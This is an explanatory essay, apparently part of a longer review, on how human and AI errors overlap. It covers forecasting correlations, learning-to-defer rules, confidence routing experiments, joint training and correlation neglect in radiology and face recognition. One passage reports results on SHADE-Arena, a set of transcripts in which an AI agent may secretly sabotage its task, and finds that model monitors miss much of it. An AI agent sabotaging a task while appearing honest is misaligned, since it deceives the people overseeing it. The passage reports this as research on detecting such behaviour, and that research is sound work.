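Both contain the term q − Y, which is pure luck. Its variance is q(1−q). If a and b average zero and are independent of each other and of the outcome, the correlation between the errors is

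q(1−q) / √((q(1−q) + variance of a) · (q(1−q) + variance of b)).

For a fair coin toss, q(1−q) is 0.25. If each forecaster's misjudgements have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, their variance is 0.01 and the correlation is 0.25/0.26, or 0.96. That is almost the same as the figure for ForecastBench, even though these two forecasters share no mistakes of judgement. If both correctly answered 50% every time, the correlation would be 1.

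Luck matters less for events that are easier to predict, so it may not explain all of the 0.963. But Byun and Wilder don't describe correcting for luck, and without a correction the figure doesn't show how similarly the experts and GPT-5 misjudge the future.

The scores behind the figure are also odd. Byun and Wilder report the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25 at worst, but the experts scored 0.514 and GPT-5 scored 0.451, both much worse. When the researchers told GPT-5 to give an unreasonable prediction, in the opposite direction from typical forecasters, its score improved to 0.216. The paper doesn't explain these results. Perhaps the experts and the model were confidently wrong about most of the questions, or perhaps some outcomes in the data are reversed.

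The result for the social-science experiments is more informative because the forecasters predicted an average effect over many survey respondents, which depends much less on luck than a single event does. Some sampling error remains, and it enters both forecasters' errors, so it may account for part of even the modest 0.216.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data. The paper concludes that asking all three models is only slightly more informative than asking one. Its comparison with humans is fair only if luck contributed equally to the errors in the human studies.

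### Asking a model to make different mistakes

Byun and Wilder then tried to reduce the overlap by changing the instructions to the model. They wanted a negative correlation because their theory guarantees that the model's forecast is beneficial in that case, even if its quality is uncertain. They tried seven kinds of instruction on ForecastBench and five of these on the survey experiments. The correlation became negative in only one of these 12 combinations. It stayed positive even when they told the model that its errors should be negatively correlated with people's.

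The table gives the correlations that they report in full.

| Instruction to the model | ForecastBench | Survey experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecast | 0.963 | 0.216 |
| Estimate the human error and correct for it | 0.995 | 0.175 |
| Take the opposite side from typical forecasters | 0.498 | −0.338 |
| Reason differently from its own first attempt | 0.966 | 0.213 |
| Reason differently from a human's explanation | 0.985 | n/a |
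| Ignore the background information | 0.967 | n/a |

On ForecastBench, four of the five special instructions in the table slightly raised the correlation. The two largest increases came from prompts that included either a summary of the human forecasters' forecasts or one of their explanations. Showing a model what people think may pull its answer towards theirs, even when the aim is to make its answer differ, and it means the two answers are no longer independent. Telling the model to ignore the background information made almost no difference, as we would expect if most of the correlation came from luck.

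Only the instruction to take the opposite side had a large effect. In the survey experiments, it raised the mean squared error of the model's own forecasts from 0.0285 to 0.0351 but made them slightly more useful to combine with human ones. The human forecasts alone, after rescaling to fit the results, had an error of 0.00524. Adding the model's ordinary forecasts reduced this to 0.00510, and adding its contrarian ones instead reduced it to 0.00490. The gains are small because the people were far more accurate than the model. An instruction to disagree also gives the model no new knowledge about the question. For a router, the contrarian forecasts are a poor substitute for the ordinary ones because their error is larger.

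How well human and model forecasts combine also depends on the topic. Byun and Wilder worked out the best weights for combining them on all topics but one, then tested those weights on the topic they left out. For experiments on attitudes to immigration, the error was about six times as large as with weights from the same topic. For experiments on gender norms, it was slightly smaller than with same-topic weights. A team that has measured how its experts and its model relate on one topic can't assume that the result will hold on another.

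### Whether better models err more like people

Two language models usually share more errors than a person and a model do. In the medical study, pairs of models agreed more often on wrong diagnoses. On safety tasks, Shi and colleagues found a φ of 0.60 between two models, compared with 0.41 between people and models.

The overlap between models also increases with their accuracy. Kim and colleagues tested 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another, and used a regression to find which pairs most often give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among the 71 models, this rate averages about 60%, but it rises to about 74% for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Among the 349, coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture about 8, but accuracy still mattered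 after accounting for both. Some of the overlap has no obvious explanation. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them.

Goel and colleagues report the same trend using CAPA, their probability-based measure. Part of the trend may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong and two good models both give the right answer, they count as having made the same error. Such questions make up a growing share of a model's "errors" as it improves.

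Shared errors make one model a poor judge of another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that match its own. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged the answers of two other models, accepting 71% of those from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The small Qwen model was less accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, which had an answer key. It was right 41% of the time, compared with 51% for the Llama model.

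There is much less evidence on this trend for pairs of a person and a model. Athreya and Malladi's silhouette study is the most useful because it covers so many models. They found only a weak relationship between a model's accuracy and its κ with people, with a rank correlation of 0.38. If you pick two of their models at random, the more accurate one has the lower κ 37% of the time. SigLIP, an image model from Google, was more accurate than people but shared relatively few of their errors, while CLIP, a similar model from OpenAI, was about as accurate as people and overlapped with them almost as much as they did with each other. Athreya and Malladi conclude that how a model is trained matters more than its accuracy or size. Their study compares many models at one point in time, on one task with 80 pictures, so it can't show how the overlap changes as a single line of models improves.

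κ is also a misleading way to follow such a trend, because its maximum falls as the model pulls ahead of the people. With people who are right 72% of the time, a model that is right on more than about 89% of the silhouettes can't reach the human level of 0.489, whatever errors it makes. For a model that is right on 95%, the maximum is 0.24, and at that value people correct none of its errors. A falling κ could therefore look like growing independence while people were becoming less able to help. A more direct record would give the same items to the same people for each new model, and report how many of the model's errors they get right.

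## The best deferral rule and why it can miss shared errors

A person who could correct a third of a model's errors is useful only if the router sends them those cases. The router has to choose before anyone knows the correct answer, so it relies on estimates of how likely the model and the person are to be right.

### The loss and the rule that minimises it

For each item, let x be the information that the model receives, y the correct answer and m the human's answer. Mozannar and Sontag allow the human to have information beyond x, such as a conversation with the patient. A classifier h turns x into the model's answer. The router r turns x into a decision, with r(x) = 1 for "defer" and r(x) = 0 for "keep the model's answer". The loss on one item is

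(1 − r(x)) · I{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · I{m ≠ y},

where I{...} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. The average loss over all items is the error rate of the human and model together.

To minimise it, take all the items with the same x and compare two options:

1. Keep the model's answer. The model should then give the most probable answer. If 70% of patients with this x have pneumonia, it should answer "pneumonia", and it will be wrong 30% of the time.
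2. Defer. The final answer is then wrong with probability 1 − P(human right | x). If radiologists are right about 85% of these patients, they are wrong 15% of the time.

Deferring is better for these patients. In general, the router should defer when

P(human right | x) ≥ the largest P(y | x) among the possible answers y.

As with the unpigmented melanomas, the model's uncertainty alone doesn't justify deferring. If the probabilities on a blurred scan are 55% and 45% and radiologists are right half the time, the router should keep the model's answer, because 55% is higher than 50%. If asking the human carries a penalty, the router subtracts it from the left-hand side and defers less often.

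P(human right | x) averages over everything that x leaves out. A doctor may have noticed something at the bedside that makes this patient an exception, but the router can only use how often doctors are right about patients with the same data.

### How a surrogate loss trains the rule

Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so a training method has to learn them from past items that have both a correct answer and a human answer. The loss above is hard to train on directly because it changes in jumps. A small change to a neural network usually leaves all its decisions the same, so the loss also stays the same and doesn't indicate which direction is better. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that is easier to minimise.

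Their method treats "defer" as one more class. For a task with K possible answers, the network produces K + 1 scores, and a standard formula (the softmax) converts them into positive shares that add up to 1. Call the shares p_y for each answer y and p_defer for deferral. The surrogate loss on a training item is

−log p_y − I{m = y} · log p_defer,

where y is the correct answer. Each term is large when its share is small. If the human got the item wrong, only the first term remains. This is the cross-entropy loss that engineers use for ordinary classifiers, and training on it raises the share of the correct answer. If the human got the item right, training also raises the share of deferral. The two shares then compete, since they can't add up to more than 1.

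For items with the same x, the average loss weights −log p_y by P(y | x) and −log p_defer by P(human right | x). A weighted sum of this kind is smallest when the shares are proportional to the weights. The weights add up to 1 + P(human right | x), so the best shares are

p_y = P(y | x) / (1 + P(human right | x))

p_defer = P(human right | x) / (1 + P(human right | x)).

Dividing all the values by the same number doesn't change their order, so deferral has the largest share exactly when the optimal rule is to defer. For the pneumonia patients, the shares are 0.38 for "pneumonia", 0.16 for "no pneumonia" and 0.46 for deferral.

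This property, called consistency, means that whatever minimises the surrogate also minimises the real loss. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) explain that this guarantee assumes a search over all possible functions, whereas engineers always train a limited class of them. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) shows that earlier methods could fail to find a good pair even when a linear classifier and a linear router existed that together made no errors. It also proves that finding such a pair is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case. Mao and colleagues offer surrogates with a guarantee for the error-free case. *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier losses also produced poorly fitted classifiers when consulting the expert had an extra cost.

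You can recover a trained router's estimate of the human's accuracy from p_defer, because p_defer / (1 − p_defer) equals P(human right | x) at the minimum of the surrogate loss. In practice, a network may set p_defer above one half, which gives an estimated accuracy above 100%. *No Need for ”Learning” to Defer?* (2025) describes a later surrogate by Verma and Nalisnick that gives calibrated estimates of the expert's accuracy.

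### Where correlation enters

Let a(x) be the model's error rate on items with a given x, and b(x) the human's. For each x, the optimal rule uses whichever of the two has the lower error rate, so its overall error rate is the average of min{a(x), b(x)} over x. The probability that both are wrong doesn't appear in this formula.

Suppose a hundred scans look alike to the router, and the model would be wrong on 18 of them and the human on 5. If the router defers all hundred, there will be 5 errors, whether or not the model would have got those 5 wrong too, because nobody uses the model's answers.

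Wei, Cao and Feng (2024), in *Exploiting Human-AI Dependence for Learning to Defer*, object that the original optimal rule ignores the dependence between the model and the expert, and they propose a consistent loss that uses it. Their loss may well help train a better router from limited data. But once both error rates at each x are known, a router that sees only x can't achieve an error rate there below the smaller of the two.

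Correlation makes deferral less useful when the human's and the model's error rates are high at the same values of x. The smaller of the two rates is then high there too, so even the best deferral rule has a high error rate on those inputs. This is the covariance of difficulty from Eckhardt and Lee's analysis.

Suppose items come in two equally common types, A and B. The model is wrong on 18% of type A and 2% of type B, or 10% on average. The human is wrong on 20% on average, and the table shows three ways those errors could be split between the types. The last column is for a router that defers whenever the model is unsure, which here means on all of type A. The values of φ assume that human and model errors are independent within each type.

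| Human's error rate on A | Human's error rate on B | φ | Best rule | Errors under the best rule | Errors under "defer when unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | −0.1 | Defer A | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 0 | Never defer | 10% | 11% |
| 35% | 5% | 0.1 | Never defer | 10% | 18.5% |

In the top row, the human does well on type A, where the model is weak. Deferring type A gives error rates of 5% on A and 2% on B, an average of 3.5%. In the bottom row, the human also finds type A hard. The model is more accurate on both types, so the best rule never defers and the error rate stays at 10%. "Defer when unsure" still sends type A to the human, who gets 35% of it wrong, and this nearly doubles the error rate.

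Deferral helps only if the human is more accurate than the model on some group of items that the router can recognise. Independent errors don't guarantee this. In the middle row, the errors are independent, but the human is wrong on 20% of type A items and the model on 18%.

A φ of 0.1 would look harmless in an audit. In the bottom row, the model is wrong and the human is right on 6.8% of all items, so an oracle router could cut the error rate from 10% to 3.2%. But the actual router uses only an item's type, and within each type deferring loses more right answers than it gains. On type A, the human would correct the model on 11.7% of items and replace a right answer with a wrong one on 28.7%. A large opportunity (Ω) therefore helps only if some recognisable group of items has more opportunity than override risk (R).

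"Defer when unsure" matches the best rule in the top row because the human happens to be accurate on the items the model often gets wrong. Deferring below some confidence threshold is always the best rule if the model's confidence equals its true chance of being right and the human is equally accurate on every item. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues study people who either accept a model's recommendation or solve the task themselves, and explicitly assume that the human has the same accuracy, a, on every item. This assumption rules out the bottom row, where the human and the model tend to get the same items wrong.

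### Confident joint errors escape twice

Now suppose that 20 in every 1,000 items are of a rare type. The model and the human are each 95% sure of their answers on these items, but the model gets 12 of the 20 wrong and the human gets 14 wrong.

A router that relies on the model's confidence leaves all 20 items to the model, which gets 12 wrong. If engineers correct the overconfidence, so that the model reports 40% confidence on this type, the router starts to defer these items and the number of errors rises from 12 to 14. Suppose instead that the hospital trains its doctors to recognise the rare type, but the model stays overconfident. The doctors could now correct the errors, but the router never sends them the items, so deferral helps only if the engineers also correct the overconfidence.

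The router doesn't send these shared errors to the human, who wouldn't fix them anyway. The optimal rule can't catch them either. It would correctly estimate that the model is right on 40% of these items and the human on 30%, so it would keep the model's answers.

A real router may do even worse. A training set of 1,000 items contains only about 20 of this type, so the estimate of the human's accuracy on them has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, assuming the training method separates these items from the rest at all.

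### When routing by confidence works

Two experiments with language models show how much human accuracy matters on items the model is uncertain about. Both used majority votes from people recruited online and routed items by the model's confidence.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested fact-checking at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from responses by Gemini, Google's language model. Careful human raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. A fact-checking model searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave that verdict. Separately, 475 people rated the same sentences without seeing the model's output, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence.

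The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the human majority on 80.6%. Using the human verdict whenever the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower raised accuracy to 89.3%, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.012). This rule deferred 280 sentences. The figures for the other 1,638 can be calculated from the published ones.

| Model's confidence | Sentences | Model right | Human majority right |
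|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

People also did worse on the sentences that were hard for the model, so their difficulties partly overlapped. But human accuracy was only 11 points lower on these sentences than on the rest, while the model's was 32 points lower, so humans did better than the model on the hard ones. Deferral corrected about 30 more errors than it introduced. Jain and colleagues attribute this gain to the model's fairly good calibration and to the partial independence between human and model difficulty.

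The 89.3% figure is probably a little optimistic, because the researchers tried a small set of thresholds and chose the one that gave the highest accuracy on these same sentences. Still, any threshold in a fairly wide range beat the model alone. When they collected new ratings from people with more practice, the same threshold gave 90.3%. That supports the part of the result that depends on human ratings, though the sentences and the model's answers were the same.

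In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026; a different group from Xu, Dickens and colleagues, who studied distorted pictures) tried to repeat this success on a wider range of tasks. They collected 1,886 items from nine sources, including reading comprehension, graduate-level science, factual questions, logic puzzles and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence. Three to five people also answered each item without the model's help, from a pool of 420. The researchers dropped one source because the model answered 98.3% of its items correctly. They used 40% of the remaining items to calibrate confidence and choose thresholds, and tested the routers on the other 952.

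| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items tested | 1,918 | 952 |
| Model alone | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Human majority alone | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| Best routing | 89.3% | 69.3% |
| Low-confidence items | 280 | 122 |
| Model on those items | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| Human majority on those items | 71.3% | 35.2% |

The best routers gained 0.4 percentage points, which is four items out of 952. All the methods left between 93% and 99% of items with the model.

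People were right on only about 29% of the items that the model got wrong. Items that people got right and the model got wrong made up 8.9% of the total (Ω), whereas independent errors with the same accuracies would have given about 15.5%. The published figures imply a correlation (φ) of about 0.29 between the model's errors and people's. An oracle router would still have gained 8.9 points, but the actual routers achieved less than a twentieth of that gain.

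The low-confidence items explain much of the failure. People did better than the model on such items in the fact-checking experiment, but slightly worse here. Neither was right on 57 of the 122 items, so even a perfect deferral rule would have reached only 53.3% accuracy on them. Individual people were right 43.5% of the time when the model was right, but only 19.3% when it was wrong.

The results differ a lot by task. On the factual questions, which are closest to the earlier experiment, people got 9 of the 20 low-confidence items right and the model got 6. Those three extra items account for most of the total gain of four. On the 11 low-confidence items from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, both scored zero. Low confidence correctly identified model errors there, but sending those items to people recruited online would have taken their time without correcting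 any answers.

The deception transcripts have the opposite problem. Xu and colleagues measured discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This probability was about 0.81 on a mixture of 191 items from all the tasks. It was about 0.50 on the 306 deception transcripts, the same as guessing, for all 39 ways of computing confidence that they tried. The main cause was SHADE-Arena, a collection of transcripts in which an AI agent may be secretly sabotaging its task. The model was right on only 59.4% of these, but its confidence stayed high. Recalibration can't fix this because the confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

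People might have corrected some of those confident errors. They disagreed with the model on 60% of the SHADE-Arena transcripts, compared with about 51% if their errors had been independent. According to Xu and colleagues, people noticed signs of familiar kinds of fraud, while the model noticed departures from the task's instructions, such as wrong payment amounts. Opposite biases could also explain part of the disagreement. If one party calls too many transcripts suspicious and the other too few, they will make different errors even if neither can tell sabotage from honest work, and a router gains nothing from that difference.

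A router can therefore find errors on Humanity's Last Exam that people can't fix. On SHADE-Arena, people may be able to fix the errors, but a router can't find them. When the model and people share a blind spot, the router can't find the errors and people can't fix them either.

Some patterns suggest routing by kind of question instead of by confidence. All 12 factual questions that only people got right needed a single lookup, while the model did better on questions that chained several facts. But the researchers found these patterns by reading the items afterwards, and would need new items to test them.

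The experiment can't rule out a larger benefit from deferral. Xu and colleagues estimate that it had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain as small as 0.4 points. It also tested only one model, and its participants weren't specialists. Doctors or chemists might have corrected more of the science errors. Participants could also use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, which may have made their errors more like the model's.

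### Training the model around the human

Both experiments kept the model fixed and looked for a router that suited it. Another approach is to change the model so it does better where the human is weak.

Mozannar and Sontag use an example with two groups of items to show why training the model together with the router can help. The human classifies the larger group perfectly. The model can only draw a straight line between classes, and no straight line works for both groups together. If engineers train the model alone, the result is a compromise that does badly on both groups. If they train it together with the router, the router can send the larger group to the human, and the model can be fitted to the smaller group, where a straight line works.

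Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, tested joint training on real data. In one version, a number q(x) between 0 and 1 sets how much weight the human's answer gets during training. The loss compares the correct answer with the mixture

q(x) · human's answer + (1 − q(x)) · model's answer,

and adds a charge of c · q(x) for the human's time. Where q(x) is close to 1, the model's mistakes hardly affect the loss, so training improves the model mainly on the items it will have to answer alone. A more elaborate version estimates how much a human answer would improve the decision, and asks for one when the improvement is worth the cost.

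One of the tasks was to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Pathologists working under realistic time pressure had judged 127 slides, and an expert with unlimited time had supplied the correct answers. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell on 10% of the slides, and two measurable features were enough to identify these slides. An ordinary model with a separately trained router had an error rate of 29% on them. Training the model and router together reduced it to zero. In exchange, the model made more errors on another group of slides, where the pathologists were almost perfect.

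A remedy for shared errors should produce this pattern, but the effect was small. A tenth of the 127 slides is about 13, so a 29% error rate means errors on only about four slides. The total loss (errors plus a penalty for asking) fell by 2%. The gains were larger for simple models. On a second task, classifying galaxies, joint training reduced the loss by an average of 39% for the simplest version and about 9% for a version with one more layer.

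Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) explain this trend with a theorem in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*. They measure how flexible a class of models is by its VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. For any class of classifiers, there is some task and some human for which training the model separately lowers accuracy by at least 1/(d + 1). A linear classifier with nine inputs has d = 10, so it can lose at least 9 percentage points. For well-chosen classes, the largest possible loss is at most the router's VC dimension divided by the classifier's, so it is close to zero when the classifier is far more flexible than the router. Charusaie and colleagues stress that a flexible model may still need to defer to people, though it may not need to be trained with them in mind.

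The method also needs answers to the training items from the people who will do the work. Charusaie and colleagues give the example of a hospital that installs a system for reading chest X-rays and has to learn the strengths and weaknesses of its own radiologists. Separate training can use the much larger datasets that have correct answers but no human ones. Specialising the model is also risky because, if the pathologists leave and their replacements struggle with different slides, nobody may be good at the slides that were left to the original pathologists.

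Training a model to maximise the team's payoff can actually lower it. Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise the team's expected payoff, as calculated from the model's own probabilities. The payoffs from the actual decisions fell on all four of their real datasets, which covered lending, reoffending and deaths in hospital.

Joint training can remove a shared error only if the model can learn the right answer from x. It worked on the cancer slides because the training data included the correct answers and the two features identified where the pathologists went wrong. If neither x nor the reference labels contain the missing information, shifting the model's capacity between cases won't supply it.

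### Testing what the human adds

Before paying for human judgement, a hospital can check whether its doctors add information that its models lack. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah look for groups of items that a class of models can't distinguish. They call a group indistinguishable if, within it, no model's prediction has a covariance with the correct answer greater than α, a small number. If the human's answer still clearly covaries with the correct answer inside that group, the human is contributing information that the models lack.

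They prove that, within each such group, a simple formula based on the human's answer has a mean squared error at least 4 · (covariance)² − 2α below that of any model in the class.

Their main test used 500 chest X-rays and eight algorithms from a public competition. The task was to spot atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. The majority verdict of five radiologists counted as the correct answer, and three other radiologists were the humans tested. Overall, the radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. But for 148 patients (29.6%), all eight algorithms answered "positive", so they couldn't distinguish patients with atelectasis from those without it in this group. The radiologists partly could.

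The published rates imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 didn't, so we can work out what deferral would have achieved.

| | Only the radiologist right (Ω) | Only the algorithms right (R) | Both wrong | Net effect of deferring all 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 24 | +1 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 22 | −9 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 34 | +1 |

All three radiologists had useful information, as Alur and colleagues conclude. But deferring to them on the whole group would have gained one correct answer with each of two radiologists and lost nine with the third. The radiologists caught some of the algorithms' false alarms but missed a similar or larger number of real cases. Deferral would help if false alarms were much more harmful than missed cases, but in medicine missed cases are often more harmful. To use the radiologists' information fully, a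 system would have to combine their answers with the model's. *Defer-and-Fusion* (Charusaie and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can work better than choosing between them.

The test can also detect human knowledge in cases that a confidence-based router would never send to a person. In a second experiment, people and algorithms used photographs of groups to predict which had succeeded in an escape room, a game in which players solve puzzles to get out. Alur and colleagues built a predictor that was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of people. All the predictor's estimates of a group's chance of success were below 10% or above 90%, so it was confident about every photograph even though it got more than a quarter of them wrong. People's answers still carried information about the outcome at each level of the predictor's estimates, including when it gave a group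 no chance of success.

Finding indistinguishable groups is difficult for large, flexible classes of models, and the method assumes that future items will resemble past ones. It also measures only what the human adds. A hospital that found a covariance of zero in some group of patients would learn that its doctors add nothing there, but not whether the answers are already right or the doctors and the models are wrong together. For 22 to 34 of the 42 healthy patients, depending on the radiologist, the human made the same mistake as all eight algorithms.

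## How a model's output causes errors in the human reviewer

In almost all the measurements so far, people answered without seeing the model's output. In practice, a radiologist often reads a scan with the software's findings on the same screen, and a police officer may compare a photograph with faces picked out by a computer search. An error correlation (φ) measured without this exposure can be far too low for these reviewers, because seeing the model's output adds shared errors.

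A model's output causes errors in the human reviewer in three ways. The most familiar is over-reliance, where the reviewer accepts the model's wrong answer despite knowing enough to reach the right one alone.

Correlation neglect is subtler, because the human may weigh the model's answer carefully and still go wrong. Suppose half the patients with certain symptoms have pneumonia. A doctor sees a shadow on the X-ray and puts the chance at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Software that has read the same X-ray also gives 80%. If the doctor and the software had separate evidence, the odds would multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the software reacted to the same shadow, its answer adds no evidence and the doctor should stay at 80%. If the shadow turns out to be harmless, a doctor who went up to 94% has made the same mistake as the software, and is more confident in it than before seeing the software's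 answer.

A model can cause human errors even when the reviewer never sees its answer, because it determines which items reach the reviewer. It may select items with a misleading feature that also fools people. The reviewer then makes more errors because the items are much harder, even though the reviewer's skill hasn't changed.

Researchers can detect over-reliance by giving people the same items with and without the model's output. They can detect selection by comparing people's accuracy on items the model picked with their accuracy on items picked at random. Correlation neglect is harder to detect, because researchers must estimate how much evidence the human and the model share.

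### Searching for look-alikes

Face recognition searches are a clear case of selection. An investigator submits a photograph of an unknown person, and the software returns the most similar faces from a database. A human then decides whether any of them belongs to that person.

Suppose an officer would confuse the person in the photograph with one stranger in 10,000. The officer would almost never declare a false match when shown a random stranger. But a database of a million people contains about 100 whom the officer would confuse with that person. If the software scores resemblance roughly as people do, its list will consist largely of these 100. If the person isn't in the database, every face on the list is wrong, and the software has selected each one because it resembles the person. A larger database makes the problem worse because it contains more look-alikes.

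In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists of candidates that a system for screening passport applications had selected from a large database. Participants made errors more than 50% of the time with adult faces and more than 60% with children's, notably worse than in earlier studies of matching unfamiliar faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Highly trained facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points, so training or careful recruitment can help, but practice alone apparently doesn't.

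A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows how selection can undermine a second check. Kashmir Hill described the case in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (New York Times, 2020). After a man stole watches from a shop in 2018, the state police ran a still from the surveillance video through a face recognition search. The search returned the driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft. Detectives put this photograph in a lineup of six and showed the lineup to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on the video. The contractor picked out Williams. Police arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

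Williams was in the lineup only because the software had found a resemblance between him and the man in the video. Someone comparing the photographs with the same video was likely to see that resemblance too, so the contractor could repeat the software's mistake without trusting the software or even knowing about it. The lineup therefore didn't independently confirm the search result, though it appeared to.

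Routing by confidence also selects which items people review, though less severely. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people were less accurate on the sentences the router sent them than on the rest, but still more accurate than the model.

### Counting the same evidence twice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out when correlation neglect makes advice harmful. In its model, a person estimates an unknown quantity, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital. The person starts from a known average μ₀, has a private estimate H, and receives an estimate A from an AI system.

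The known average, the human's estimate and the AI's estimate have precisions τ₀, τ_H and τ_A. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error, so a higher precision means a more exact estimate. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has.

A person who believes the sources are independent will average them, weighting each by its precision:

(τ₀·μ₀ + τ_H·H + τ_A·A) / T, where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

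If the sources really were independent, the expected squared error of this average would be 1/T. But the human's and the AI's errors have a covariance of λ/τ_H. In the variance of the weighted sum, this covariance is multiplied by 2·τ_H·τ_A, which adds 2λτ_A, and dividing the sum by T divides its variance by T². The expected squared error, which Amin and colleagues call the loss, is therefore

1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

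Without advice, the loss is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H).

If the known average has a precision of 1, the human 4 and the AI 1, the human's loss without advice is 1/5, or 0.2. With the AI's advice, the total precision T is 6 and the loss is 1/6 + λ/18, where λ is the overlap. This loss reaches 0.2 when λ is 0.6, and above that the human does better without the advice.

| Overlap (λ) | Human alone | With advice, ignoring the overlap | With advice, allowing for the overlap |
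|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 0.3 | 0.200 | 0.183 | 0.182 |
| 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.193 |
| 0.9 | 0.200 | 0.217 | 0.199 |

The last column is never above 0.2, because the AI's answer still contains some new information and a person who allowed for the overlap would use it. The harm comes entirely from how the person uses the answer. Correlation neglect also makes the person overconfident. The person in the third column expects a loss of 0.167 whatever the overlap, but at an overlap of 0.9 the true loss is 30% higher.

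In this model, advice helps if the overlap is below one half. Above one half, it helps only if τ_A is greater than (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1). A weak AI that mostly repeats what the person knows is therefore the most likely to do harm. If the overlap in the example were 0.8, the AI would need a precision above 3 for its advice to help. If the AI is very precise, the person's double counting can make the advised answer less accurate than the AI's own. At an overlap of 0.6, this happens when the AI's precision is above about 5.4.

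The model assumes that people know exactly how precise each source is and misjudge only the overlap. A follow-up, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), covers yes/no decisions and adds a trust factor β, where 1 means no distrust and 0.5 means the person gives the AI half the weight they otherwise would. If someone ignores the overlap completely, a sufficiently weak AI does harm when λ exceeds 1 − β/2. This threshold is again 0.5 with full trust but rises to 0.75 when β is 0.5, so distrust partly protects people against counting evidence twice.

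Kong and colleagues estimated these quantities from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with help from an AI model. The overlap was only 0.07 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.13 for Meta's smaller Llama-3.1-8b. It was highest in mathematics, at about 0.20, and close to zero in moral reasoning. The workers' β was about 0.29, so even ignoring the overlap completely would have done harm only if the overlap was above 0.86. Kong and colleagues could rule out that the workers ignored it completely, but couldn't tell how far they allowed for it. Double counting was a minor problem on these questions, but it should matter more when the human and the model study the same image.

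### Radiologists reading the same X-ray as the software

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied such a case with 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 patients. The software, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and estimated the probability of each of several conditions from the X-ray alone. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and the experiment varied whether they also saw the software's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Five other radiologists, all chest specialists, supplied the reference labels.

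Comparing a doctor's judgments of the same patient with and without the software helps show how the doctor uses it. One group of doctors therefore judged every patient under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. Another group judged each patient first without the software and then with it.

The software was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its probabilities didn't improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists did move their own probabilities towards the software's. Their diagnoses got better when its predictions were very confident and worse when they were uncertain. The software also improved the diagnoses of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were confident. Seeing the clinical history, which the software didn't have, did improve their diagnoses.

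Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with a formula for how a radiologist might combine the two sources:

log odds after seeing the software = b · (evidence from the software) + d · (log odds from the radiologist's own reading).

The software's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its output would be if the patient had the condition than if not. An ideal reasoner would set both b and d to 1 and calculate the software's evidence given what they had already seen. A radiologist whose b is smaller than d gives the software too little weight relative to their own reading. A radiologist who calculates the software's evidence as if they hadn't already looked at the X-ray commits a form of correlation neglect.

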